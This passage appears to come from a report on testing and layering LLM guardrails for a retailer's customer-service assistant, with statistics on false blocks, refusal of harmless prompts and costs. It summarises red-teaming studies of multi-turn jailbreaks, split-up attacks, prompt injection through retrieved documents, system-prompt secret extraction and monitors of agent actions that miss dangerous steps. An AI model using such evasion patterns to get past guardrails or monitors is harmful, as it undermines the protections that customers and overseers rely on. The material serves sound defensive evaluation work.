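A text of 32,768 words contains 64 parts of 512 words. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless part with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks a harmless text of *N* parts is

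1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

The retailer's ordinary prompt of about 5,600 words would have 11 parts.

| False-block rate per part | Ordinary prompt, 11 parts | Long document, 64 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

A guard that wrongly flags one short message in a hundred would block almost half of these long documents. To wrongly block only 1% of the documents, it could wrongly flag only about one part in 6,400. Confirming that rate would require testing about 19,000 harmless parts without a single wrong flag.

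Real errors aren't independent. A guard that wrongly flags one paragraph about sharpening knives will probably flag the next, so the errors fall in fewer documents than the formula predicts. In LongGuard, the average share of safe texts wrongly flagged rose from 14.22% with one part to 22.15% with eight and 34.93% with 64. If each part had an independent 14.22% risk, the share with eight parts would have been about 71%. But most of those parts were filler that guards had classified as safe in advance. The retailer's correspondence hasn't been screened this way, so its rate could rise faster.

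The method also uses more computing power. At 32,768 words, the guards processed 2.94 times as many tokens as in a single check. The guards can check the parts at the same time, so the delay need not grow in proportion.

Chen and colleagues also tested a method that uses less compute and increases a guard's attention to the most relevant text. It raised F1 to 76.41% and wrongly flagged 21.94% of safe texts. For the longest texts, it used 1.76 times the original token count. The method requires access to the guard's internal computations, so it can't be used with a service that returns only verdicts.

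The retailer can avoid many of the extra checks by checking its policy documents once, when staff add them to the document store, and checking only new text during the conversation. These documents rarely change and account for three-quarters of the tokens in its example prompt.

### Harm that no single part contains

Suppose a customer writes a long account of cleaning a kettle. The first page mentions soaking it in bleach, and the last asks how much vinegar to use next. Each page is harmless on its own, but an answer that recommends vinegar could expose the customer to toxic gas. A guard that checks the pages separately never processes both facts together.

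Splitting a text into overlapping parts can help when a boundary would otherwise cut through a harmful sentence. Kasundra and colleagues used overlaps for a small guard that could read only 512 tokens at once. Overlaps don't help when the two facts are 3,000 words apart. Checking the whole text as well may let the guard connect them, but dilution makes that check less reliable.

An output check can catch this kind of harm more easily because the answer is usually short and brings the dangerous elements together. In the kettle example, the output classifier would need the earlier mention of bleach as well as the draft answer and the last question.

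### Three ways to check a conversation

A conversation presents the same difficulty over time, and a business can choose between three basic designs.

The cheapest guardrail checks only the latest message. Each message is short, so harmless text does little to dilute any harmful content, but the guardrail can't detect a harmful goal that a customer has split across several messages.

A second design sends the guard the whole history at every turn. The guard can connect the messages, but must process them all again each time. If each exchange adds 300 tokens, checking 20 exchanges one at a time takes 6,000 tokens, while checking the full history at every turn takes 63,000. A harmful message also becomes a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows.

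The third design keeps a running risk score for the conversation. The software updates it after each turn and intervenes when the score reaches a threshold. This can take little compute, but the score reflects only the signals its designers chose to include.

Whichever design the business chooses, every check is another chance of a false block. A guard that wrongly stops 0.3% of turns would interrupt about 3% of harmless ten-turn conversations, if its errors were independent.

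### A running score compared with a full reading

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) built a score from three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its original subject, how many sensitive details have accumulated, and whether the assistant is refusing less often. They tested it on generated conversations, some attacks and some harmless, each with eight user messages.

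The results use AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A weighted sum of the three signals reached only 0.598. At the threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. One signal counted the names of people and places, so harmless conversations about Marie Curie and Alan Turing scored higher than attempts to collect private details about someone.

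A small model trained on the same signals did better, scoring 0.919, and kept that score when the researchers reworded the conversations. Guards that read the full transcript did better still. On a larger set with five types of attack, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 and Qwen3Guard 0.992. These conversations were short enough that dilution was only a minor problem, so the comparison favours guards that read the full transcript.

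The ranking was different for attacks written by people. On 972 conversations with three user messages each, Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.997, the trained score 0.929 and Llama Guard 0.695. The attacks came from one collection and the harmless chats from another, so differences in style could have helped a detector tell them apart. Qwen3Guard's figure is also doubtful, because the paper reports that the guard flagged every harmless chat at 90% recall, which would make an AUROC above 0.95 impossible.

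Good ranking didn't guarantee a usable threshold. On the set with five attack types, Mishra and colleagues chose thresholds that caught 90% of the generated attacks, then applied those thresholds to 1,000 ordinary chats from people using AI systems. One version of the trained score flagged 80% of these chats, and the other flagged all of them.

The researchers then chose the thresholds on the ordinary chats instead, allowing at most 1% false alarms. The version that had flagged every ordinary user now flagged none and still caught every generated attack, while the other caught 64%. The better version's threshold had risen only from 0.476 to 0.492, which leaves little room for a change in what customers write about. The researchers also measured false alarms on the same chats they had used to choose the threshold.

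The trained score was also unreliable on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers left one attack type out of training and then tested on it, the better version's AUROC ranged from 0.26 to 1.00, depending on the type. An AUROC below 0.5 means attacks tended to be scored as safer than harmless conversations.

### Separate questions about the same conversation

A guard can also answer several narrow questions instead of producing one score. Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, used a small general model to ask four:

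- What would answering this request actually accomplish?
- Is the user claiming a role or permission to unlock something?
- Is the conversation escalating towards a harmful goal?
- Does the draft answer contain something harmful?

A single adverse verdict blocks the turn, even if three others are reassuring. The researchers compared this system with three guards that check each message separately and two systems that reduce the whole conversation to one score. The last column shows how often each system blocked harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

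| Defence | Success of human-written multi-turn attacks | Success of attacks split into harmless-looking questions | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38% | 36% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 44% | 22% | 18% |
| Granite Guardian | 26% | 20% | 21% |
| Single score, time-weighted | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| Single score, whole conversation | 50% | 24% | 14% |
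| Four separate questions | 14% | 2% | 8% |

Each attack column is based on 50 conversations, so chance could explain why split-up attacks appeared to succeed more often with Llama Guard than with no defence. The difference between the new system and Granite Guardian on human-written attacks could also be due to chance. Guida and colleagues rebuilt the two single-score systems from published descriptions and developed their own prompts on some of the test conversations. In a later test on new conversations, however, the success rates were similar to the earlier ones, at 14% and 4%.

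A more serious gap is that the false-block figures come from single prompts, so they don't measure how often the system would block a harmless conversation. A customer who asks about a fault, then the warranty, then a refund, and grows more insistent each time, might look like someone escalating an attack.

The researchers also switched off each question in turn. Without the question about escalation, human-written attacks succeeded 16% of the time instead of 14%. Without the check on the draft answer, they succeeded 32% of the time. Reading the history stopped many attacks earlier, but checking the draft answer prevented more of the harm. The draft-answer check also caused most of the false blocks, which fell from 8% to 2% without it.

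The question about claimed permission addresses the plain false claims that Talos found in attackers' logs. It blocked 12 of 16 such attempts and none of ten harmless messages that mentioned a role. It lets through unprovable professional claims to avoid refusing real professionals.

All four questions go to the same model, which reads text the attacker wrote. Guida and colleagues acknowledge that one successful prompt injection could change all four verdicts, but they did not test this. The system also makes up to four model calls per turn, and they did not measure the resulting delay.

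The retailer could reasonably check the latest message and the draft answer at every turn, both with the last few exchanges for context. It could check the whole conversation less often, for example at every fifth message and before any refund.

### An acceptance test at real lengths

Before accepting a guardrail, the retailer needs to know how long the guardrail's inputs will be. It can record input lengths for a week and note the median, the length that only 1% of inputs exceed, and the maximum the application allows. If these are 400, 6,000 and 30,000 words, the tests should use all three lengths and at least one between 6,000 and 30,000, since some guards weaken unevenly as inputs get longer.

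Testers first check that the guardrail reads the entire input. They take a passage that the guardrail reliably flags on its own and place it at the start, middle and end of a long text. If the guardrail misses the passage only at the end, the service may be cutting the text short without reporting it. LongGuard found that guards generally missed more passages in the middle, so a miss there may be due to dilution.

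The main test then uses five sets of material:

| Material | Number | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden passages placed in real correspondence, repeated at each length | 200 | Unsafe recall by length and position |
| Harmless correspondence at each length | 3,000 per length | Share of whole documents blocked |
| Texts that are harmful only when two distant facts are combined | 50 | Unsafe recall, with and without the output check |
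| Attack conversations that reached a forbidden outcome in earlier tests | All of them | Whether the guardrail acted before the harm |
| Harmless conversations, including long complaints and changes of subject | 1,000 | Share with at least one false block |

The forbidden passages should break the retailer's own rules, and the same 200 should appear at every length so that testers can compare verdicts passage by passage. If the guardrail splits text into parts, testers must measure the false-block rate per document, because the rate per part understates how often customers are blocked. By the rule of three, a test of 3,000 harmless documents with no blocks would support a false-block rate below about 0.1%. Testers should count unreadable outputs separately and confirm what the application does with them.

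The recorded attack conversations test only whether the guardrail recognises attacks that have already worked, so the adaptive multi-turn tests with the guardrail on are still needed.

The retailer can weight false-block rates at each length by how often customers send text of that length, but this doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker chooses the length. Suppose unsafe recall is 92% at 400 words, 88% at 6,000 and 45% at 30,000. Weighting by ordinary traffic would give about 92%, but the guardrail would miss more than half of the forbidden passages if an attacker pasted in 30,000 words.

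The retailer should therefore set a minimum recall for every length it allows. If the guardrail misses that minimum at 30,000 words, the retailer can try chunked detection and repeat both the attack and the harmless tests. It can also lower the limit on customers' text to 6,000 words and pass longer documents to staff. If 1% of a million monthly exchanges included a document over that limit, staff would receive 10,000 documents a month.

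## Measuring whether added layers lower the remaining risk

A guardrail can pass an acceptance test and still add little protection, because the model may already refuse many of the attacks the guardrail catches. To find out what a guardrail adds, the retailer has to attack the same assistant with and without it.

### The configurations to compare

The comparison keeps the model, system prompt, documents, tools and forbidden outcomes the same and changes only the guardrails. Suppose the retailer is considering an input classifier, an output classifier and a payment rule. It would test the assistant in eight configurations:

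- with none of the three, so that refusal training is the main defence
- with each one alone
- with each pair
- with all three

Testing each guardrail alone shows which one to install first, but a guardrail that does well alone can add nothing when the others are present. Removing it from the full set shows whether it still contributes.

Vendors' arguments for guardrails often lack this comparison. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Cisco and SPLX both measured how often models fail, then recommended guardrails that they had not tested. A high failure rate shows that there are failures to prevent, but a guardrail may fail on the same attacks as the model.

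All eight configurations also need the same scoring method, because a poor one can hide what the model does alone. In *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, Maiorano (2026) removed a simple pattern filter placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash to measure the model's own refusals. A scorer that matched stock refusal phrases detected no refusals. On one set of reworded attacks, a model judge classified 56% to 100% of Gemini's responses as refusals, depending on the type of risk. A business using the phrase-matching scorer would have concluded that refusal training had no effect.

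### What a guardrail adds to refusals

The share of attacks that get through both defences is

share that beat the model × share of those that the guardrail misses

Claude Opus 4.6 failed against 16.2% of Cisco's multi-turn attacks. Using that rate, the table shows the effect of adding a guardrail that misses 30% of the attacks that beat the model, and of adding one that misses 70% because it tends to fail on the same attacks.

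| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 16.2% | 97% |
| Guardrail misses 30% of the attacks that beat the model | 4.9% | 63% |
| Guardrail misses 70% of them | 11.3% | 91% |

Overall recall doesn't measure how well a guardrail catches the attacks that get past the model. Out of 1,000 attacks, the model refuses 838 and fails on 162. A guardrail that flags all 838 refused attacks and only 30% of the others has a recall of 89%, yet it misses 70% of the attacks that could do harm. Testers therefore have to measure the guardrail's miss rate on the attacks that the model fails to refuse.

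One of the safeguards tested in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) was a probe on the internal activations of Llama-2-7b-chat. The probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but the results were almost the same as with no safeguard, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

The retailer needs many attacks to measure this miss rate well. Of 1,000 attacks, 162 would beat the model, and a miss rate of 30% measured on those 162 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

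Limiting retries also lowers the attacker's chance of success. With the weaker guardrail and only five attempts, it is 45%, lower than with the better guardrail and 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so these percentages illustrate the effect of persistence rather than predict it.

### Layers that fail together

The same problem arises between guardrails. If two of them miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, the share that both miss is

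*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With no correlation, the miss rates simply multiply. A positive correlation adds to the product, so the pair stops fewer attacks than its separate scores suggest.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap in guardrails that check an agent's actions before they run. The test contained 560 actions that the guardrails should have blocked. Yang compared a set of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in an action's text, with several language models acting as judges.

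| Pair | Both would miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

One judge appears in both pairs and missed 59 actions. Of those 59, the rules also missed 7, and the second judge missed 29, or about half. The second judge missed only 10.5% of all the actions, so its overall score greatly overstated what it would add to the first. The correlation between the two judges is about 0.43.

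Judges from different vendors overlapped nearly as much as judges from the same vendor. Some actions may be hard for any language model to recognise as dangerous. Yang estimated that this accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess, depending on the method, and could not identify the cause of the rest. A second guard model therefore gives the retailer less added protection than its accuracy suggests, even if it comes from another company.

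Improving a layer's own score doesn't necessarily lower the remaining risk either. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions referred to a person as missed. But every group of three judges had already caught all of the newly caught actions, so the new rules would not have stopped any additional ones.

The rules look better in this test than they would elsewhere, because their developers had used much of the collection to tune or extend them. On 87 actions from a field the rules did not cover, they missed 52.9%. Yang also did not test the rules against an adaptive attacker, and someone who knows which patterns the rules match can avoid them. The retailer's payment rule doesn't have this weakness, because it checks the shop's records.

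The result can also depend on what happens when a guardrail refers a case to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. It missed 1.4% of actions if these referrals count as caught, and 9.8% if they don't. The retailer should count a referral as a success only if staff will review it before the refund is paid.

### The return on each control

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) expressed attack results in monetary terms. They built a retrieval system around a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and gave it 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. They made 915 attack attempts of five kinds on each configuration, using Garak, an automated scanner for language model weaknesses.

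The estimated chance of success for each kind of attack was (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* attempts. With this formula, a test with no successes in 50 attempts gives an estimate of 1.9%, so it isn't treated as proof of safety. A simulation then drew a loss for each successful attack from an assumed range. For leaked personal data, the range was $5,000 to $500,000, with $50,000 the most likely value. Over 10,000 runs, the expected losses for the five kinds of attack added up to about $313,000 per attack scenario.

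The study defines the return on a control as

(expected loss without it − expected loss with it) / cost of the control

The researchers assumed that each control cost $30,000.

| Control | What it did in the test | Expected loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $313,712 | – |
| Access control | Put the personal data out of the system's reach | $18,966 | 9.83 |
| Redaction | Removed personal data from documents before the model read them | $134,425 | 5.97 |
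| NeMo Guardrails | Checked the finished answer against a written policy | $312,256 | 0.05 |

Access control cut the expected loss by about 94%. Access control and redaction both acted before the model read the data, and no attack can make a model repeat a number that is missing from its context window. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source product from Nvidia, acted only on the answer. With it in place, every attempt to extract personal data still succeeded, and no kind of attack succeeded less often. Its return of 0.05 is therefore only random variation between simulations.

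That result is evidence against the tested configuration more than against the product or output checks in general, because a policy that recognised the format of a social security number would probably have stopped many of the leaks.

The high return on access control is also hard to generalise. The researchers represented access control by making the personal data unreachable, and did not measure whether authorised users could still do their work. The retailer's assistant has to read a customer's order to answer questions about it, so some personal data will remain in the context window.

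On leaks alone, access control and redaction had almost the same return, at 5.94 and 5.89. Access control ranked higher overall because it also stopped all 500 prompt injections and most of the instructions hidden in retrieved text. Moulton and colleagues attribute this to checks that deny or rewrite requests before they reach the model, but their method description mentions only hiding the data. It is therefore unclear whether an access rule on documents would stop injections elsewhere.

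The study also can't show what guardrails add to a model with good refusal training. Three of the five kinds of attack succeeded every time against the unprotected system, so the model's refusals gave no protection against them.

The researchers also did not combine controls, and a control's return depends on which others are already in place. With access control on, the remaining expected loss from leaks was only $3,157, so adding redaction could save at most that amount on leaks, a return of about 0.1 instead of 5.89. The retailer should therefore recalculate the return each time it adds a layer.

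The retailer also needs to estimate how often attacks happen, because the published returns compare the loss in one attack scenario with a yearly cost. If the retailer expected such a scenario once in ten years, access control would return about $0.98 a year for each dollar spent. The formula is still useful if the retailer supplies its own attack frequency, success rates, losses and costs.

### Tests that found large gains

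Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) ran the full comparison on a customer-support chatbot in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. The first layer screened the user's message, the second scanned retrieved documents and labelled them by source, and the third checked the answer. The table gives averages for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Its third column shows what the attack success rate would be if each layer missed attacks independently of the others.

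| Layers | Attack success rate | Expected if independent | Harmless queries blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | – | 0% |
| Message | 44.2% | – | 5.1% |
| Documents | 51.8% | – | 1.3% |
| Answer | 38.6% | – | 6.7% |
| Message and documents | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| Message and answer | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Documents and answer | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

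The three layers together did better than would be expected if they failed independently. One plausible reason is that they cover different attack routes, since a check on the user's message can't catch an instruction in a document. The median added delay was 61 milliseconds.

The same study found that NeMo Guardrails cut the attack success rate to 35.1% with its default protections against prompt injection, which check both the user's message and the model's answer. The product had no measurable effect in Moulton and colleagues' test, where it checked only answers, so buyers can't judge its protection from the product name alone.

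Some of these results should be read with caution. Ahmed and colleagues tested their own system on fixed attacks and trained its message classifier on other attacks from the same collection. They claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones, but the separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the combined reduction is 60.1. The full system's false-block rate, reported as 4.8%, should be at least 5.1%, because the message layer alone affected 5.1% of harmless queries and adding more checks can't release a query that this layer has already blocked.

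An added layer can greatly reduce leaks even against a persistent attacker if it enforces an exact rule. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed three secrets in a system prompt and let an automated attacker revise its attempts for up to 500 rounds. A filter that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, with or without other defences. Five other defences, tested separately, all leaked severely within 277 rounds.

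A check on the user's input was the first of the five defences to break. It ran outside the assistant's model, but one of its two parts was itself a language model. Moving a defence outside the assistant's model therefore doesn't make it reliable.

Combining the defences also helped. With every defence except the output filter switched on, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored high enough to have revealed a secret. The layers together held for 500 rounds, although each had failed sooner on its own.

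The output filter's result of zero leaks is partly due to the scoring method. The filter and the scorer both looked for exact text, so a secret disclosed in another form could escape both. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells verification of such defences. The retailer can avoid the problem more simply by keeping secrets out of its prompts.

Constitutional Classifiers and the payment check in APort Vault also greatly reduced failures in the tests described earlier, though their developers ran those tests too.

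### Tests that found little gain

Alotaibi and Ahmed, who were not evaluating a product of their own, put seven published safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old model with weak refusals. They attacked each safeguard separately and some of them together, using an automated search with a large budget and a language model that rewrote its requests after reading the replies. The last column shows results for harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones.

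| Defence | Success of automated search | Success of rewriting attacker | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Probe on a middle layer of the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | Not tested | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | Not tested | 83% |

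The guard model accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success against the automated search. Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model lowered attack success from 3% to 2%, which could be due to chance, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%.

The guard model's advantage almost disappeared against the rewriting attacker. The guarded system stopped 81% of the attempts, compared with 78% for the unguarded model. With 300 attempts in each configuration, the difference could be due to chance. The comparison may understate the guard's value if attacks on the guarded system began with prompts that had already worked on the unguarded model, as they did in the automated search. Even so, a business that had tested the guard only with the automated search would have expected far more from it.

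Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried to predict how well a stack would perform from tests of its parts. They counted the attacks that had beaten each of the six weaker safeguards separately, which gave an expected success rate of 47%. When they tested the six together, 57% of attacks succeeded. The actual rate was clearly higher than predicted in five of the six stacks they tested. The retailer therefore can't replace a test of the complete system with calculations from separate tests.

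Other studies found modest or uneven effects. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025), a defence applied to the prompt reduced the attack success rate from about 36% to 28% on a model with safety training. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested four external safeguards on requests to translate hateful text. Attackers could bypass most of them, but OpenAI's Moderation API kept harmful responses below 5.3% for every model tested.

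These studies measured different attacks on different models, so averaging their results would mean little. The large, dependable gains came mostly from rules that checked an action or answer against something exact. Guardrails that evaluate the meaning of text ranged from very effective to useless, sometimes within the same study.

### What a vendor's figure can tell a buyer

Defences that look strong on a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. A vendor's block rate from a fixed test is therefore likely to be higher than the rate the defence achieves in use.

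Even a fixed test can be misleading if the guardrail's developers trained it on similar material. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public test sets but only 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects that the model's training data included the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, but in either case a buyer who relied on the public score would overestimate the model's accuracy on new prompts.

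Before accepting a figure, the retailer can ask the vendor four things:

- How many of the blocked attacks would have succeeded against the model alone?
- Could the attacker see the guardrail's responses and try again?
- Which model, settings and other guardrails did the test use?
- How many harmless messages did the same settings block?

If the vendor can't answer the first question, the retailer can estimate it by running the attacks with the product switched off.

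### The case for better refusal training instead

A business could focus on choosing a model that refuses more reliably. Refusal training avoids the delay of extra checks before or after the answer. It also protects every use of the model, including internal tools without guardrails.

In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra failed about a fifth as often as its predecessor. A business that kept the older model would need a guardrail that stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that succeed against it to get the same reduction. Few of the text-reading guardrails in these studies stopped that large a share of attacks when the attacker adapted.

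Independent testing confirms that the choice of model matters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably getting four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differ by a factor of more than 100. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. But Fable 5 comes with safety classifiers, so the ranking compares whole products and doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training.

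Extra layers can also introduce faults. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the complete stack refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that no single safeguard had refused, because some safeguards changed the input that others received. Young found that two guard models could be led into writing harmful content. An application that shows a guard's explanation to customers could pass that content on, so it should use only the verdict.

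False confidence is harder to measure. A retailer that believes its classifiers stop 95% of attacks might raise the refund limit or give the assistant access to more records. If the classifiers mostly catch attacks the model already refuses, the retailer would have more to lose with hardly any more protection. Comparing results with the guardrails on and off is a direct way to detect this mistake.

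These are good reasons to distrust a system that layers many classifiers, but they apply less to a fixed rule, which can check records that the model never receives. No exact rule exists for harmful answers, so the retailer has to compare the gain from a better model with the gain from a classifier.

Safety training and guardrails can also interact. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of jailbreak guardrails, found that guardrails relying on the model's internal computations weakened when the model had poorer safety training. GuardReasoner, a separate guard, remained strong. A model with better safety training might therefore improve one kind of guardrail and leave another unchanged.

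A new model also changes which attacks remain for the guardrails to catch. Suppose an upgrade cuts the model's failure rate from 16.2% to 5%, but the attacks that still succeed are harder to recognise. The classifier might then miss 70% of them, up from 30%. Overall attack success would fall from 4.9% to 3.5%, but the classifier would prevent only 15 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, down from 113. The retailer would be safer but would have to reassess whether the classifier is worth its cost.

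## Deciding on release: blocked customers, thresholds and retesting

A classifier's cost includes the honest customers it turns away, who can outnumber the attackers it stops.

### How many blocked exchanges are attacks

Suppose again, for illustration, that 1,000 of the retailer's 1,000,000 monthly exchanges are attacks, and that a classifier catches 70% of them. The false-block rates in the table come from Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 weapons classifiers. A classifier for refund requests could do much worse.

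| | False-block rate of 0.38% | False-block rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 700 | 700 |
| Attacks missed | 300 | 300 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | About 3,800 | About 500 |
| Share of blocks that are attacks | 16% | 58% |

The last row comes from

*ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

where *a* is the share of exchanges that are attacks, *r* is unsafe recall and *f* is the false-block rate.

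At the higher rate, the assistant would block about 127 harmless exchanges a day, compared with 17 at the lower one. Some of the blocked customers would phone the shop instead, and others would give up on a refund they were owed. If staff spent three minutes on each alert, they would need 225 hours a month at the higher rate and 60 at the lower one. About five in six alerts would be false at the higher rate, so staff could easily dismiss a real one.

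The retailer can't know in advance how many attacks to expect. If there were 100 a month instead of 1,000, attacks would fall to 2% of blocks at the higher rate and 12% at the lower one. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that 60% of one detector's alerts about misbehaving agents would be correct, assuming that 8.1% of cases are bad. If only 0.1% were bad, as at the retailer, less than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

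### False blocks and delay in business use

Most measurements on real traffic come from the companies that built the guardrail. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. *PGuard* (2026) reports results for its own guard on real harmless messages, and *HE-Guardrail* (2026) includes results for Llama Guard on test prompts.

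| Guardrail | Harmless material | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's classifier | Production traffic from several agents | Below 1% |
| Anthropic's action classifier | 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions | 0.4% |
| PGuard, several versions | Real text traffic | 3.69% to 5.05% of queries |
| Llama Guard | 1,805 prompts, 1,000 of them designed to provoke needless refusals | 1.83% |

At PGuard's rates, the retailer would block roughly 37,000 to 50,000 harmless messages a month. Even Uber's ceiling of 1% would allow almost 10,000.

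Uber's system also rejects prompts that exceed its length limit, which make up 2.1% of production traffic. A retailer with the same share of long prompts would reject 21,000 exchanges a month for length, so it should count these rejections separately.

Pal and colleagues report that their model wrongly allowed less than 2% of bad requests in production. But the same model allowed 15% of a set of generic attacks when they were choosing a classifier, so production traffic may contain easier cases.

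Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a second stage with more reasoning reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

Small samples also make false-block rates uncertain. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a rate of 0.42% for its own system, from one block among 238 harmless prompts, but the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. *BACGUARD* (2026) reports this uncertainty better. Its system blocked none of 1,732 simulated requests, and the paper gives an upper limit of 0.22% instead of claiming a rate of zero. At that limit, the retailer would still have about 2,200 false blocks a month.

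Delay seems easier to control. Excluding network and application delays, Uber's classifier took a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per check and finished nine in ten checks within about 60. Uber's engineers ruled out models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic because, with network and serving time added, those models could not reliably stay under 100 milliseconds. A retailer that buys a hosted guardrail should therefore time it from its own servers.

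Independent tests are less reassuring. *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, found that Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails marked every test prompt as malicious, while LLM Guard marked every one as harmless. The settings may explain such extreme results, and testing with a few hundred ordinary customer messages would reveal such results before launch.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the retailer's situation. In a simulated shop with 33 tools, an automated customer pressed the assistant for something the shop's policy forbade, such as a refund sent as a gift card to an outside email address. Where the policy allowed an alternative, the customer eventually asked for that instead. The assistant failed if it took a forbidden action or didn't reach the permitted outcome. Two defences reduced failures by only 8.35% and 9.41%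 on average.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also score each scenario in a way the retailer could copy. They give credit for refusals in proportion to the assistant's success on matching harmless requests. An assistant that refuses every forbidden refund but completes only half of the legitimate ones gets half the credit. The two defences did not consistently improve this score.

### Thresholds by consequence

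A single threshold for every kind of failure would treat a rude answer like a leaked address. Let *p* be the probability that an answer or action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *B* the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping it is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The table assumes that stopping a harmless exchange costs $5. The losses are also invented.

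| Possible failure | Loss | Stop when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tone | $2 | 71% |
| Undeserved refund | $60 | 7.7% |
| Disclosure of another customer's record | $5,000 | 0.1% |

The retailer would therefore send an answer that might be a little rude, but hold a refund that is probably legitimate. The threshold for disclosure is as low as the share of attacks in all traffic. A classifier that strict could block a great many honest customers, so the retailer should rely on the order lookup's access rule instead.

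The calculation needs a probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. If scores match the true probabilities in a test set where half the texts are attacks, they will be far too high when one exchange in 1,000 is an attack. Staff can correct them by labelling a sample of the retailer's own exchanges at several score levels and measuring the share that are harmful at each level.

### Block, confirm, hand over or remove

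Blocking is only one possible response, and the best choice depends on who would bear the loss.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The action breaks a rule whatever the reason | A refund larger than the purchase |
| Ask for confirmation | An honest customer would suffer from a mistake | Cancelling an order |
| Hand over to a person | The records can't settle the facts, or the customer needs care | A kettle that the customer may have dropped |
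| Remove the ability | The loss would be severe and few customers need the function | Changing the email address on an account |

Confirmation protects customers from the assistant's mistakes. It doesn't protect the retailer from a dishonest customer, who will simply say yes.

Human approval also works badly when people see too many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the routine ones they had to approve. Only 13.6% stopped it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the decline suggests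 that both customers and staff who review alerts may miss more dangerous requests as they see more of them.

The retailer should ask for approval rarely and name the exact action, such as cancelling a particular order for a $60 kettle. Anthropic found that most of its classifier's misses involved a vague approval that the classifier had treated as covering a more drastic action.

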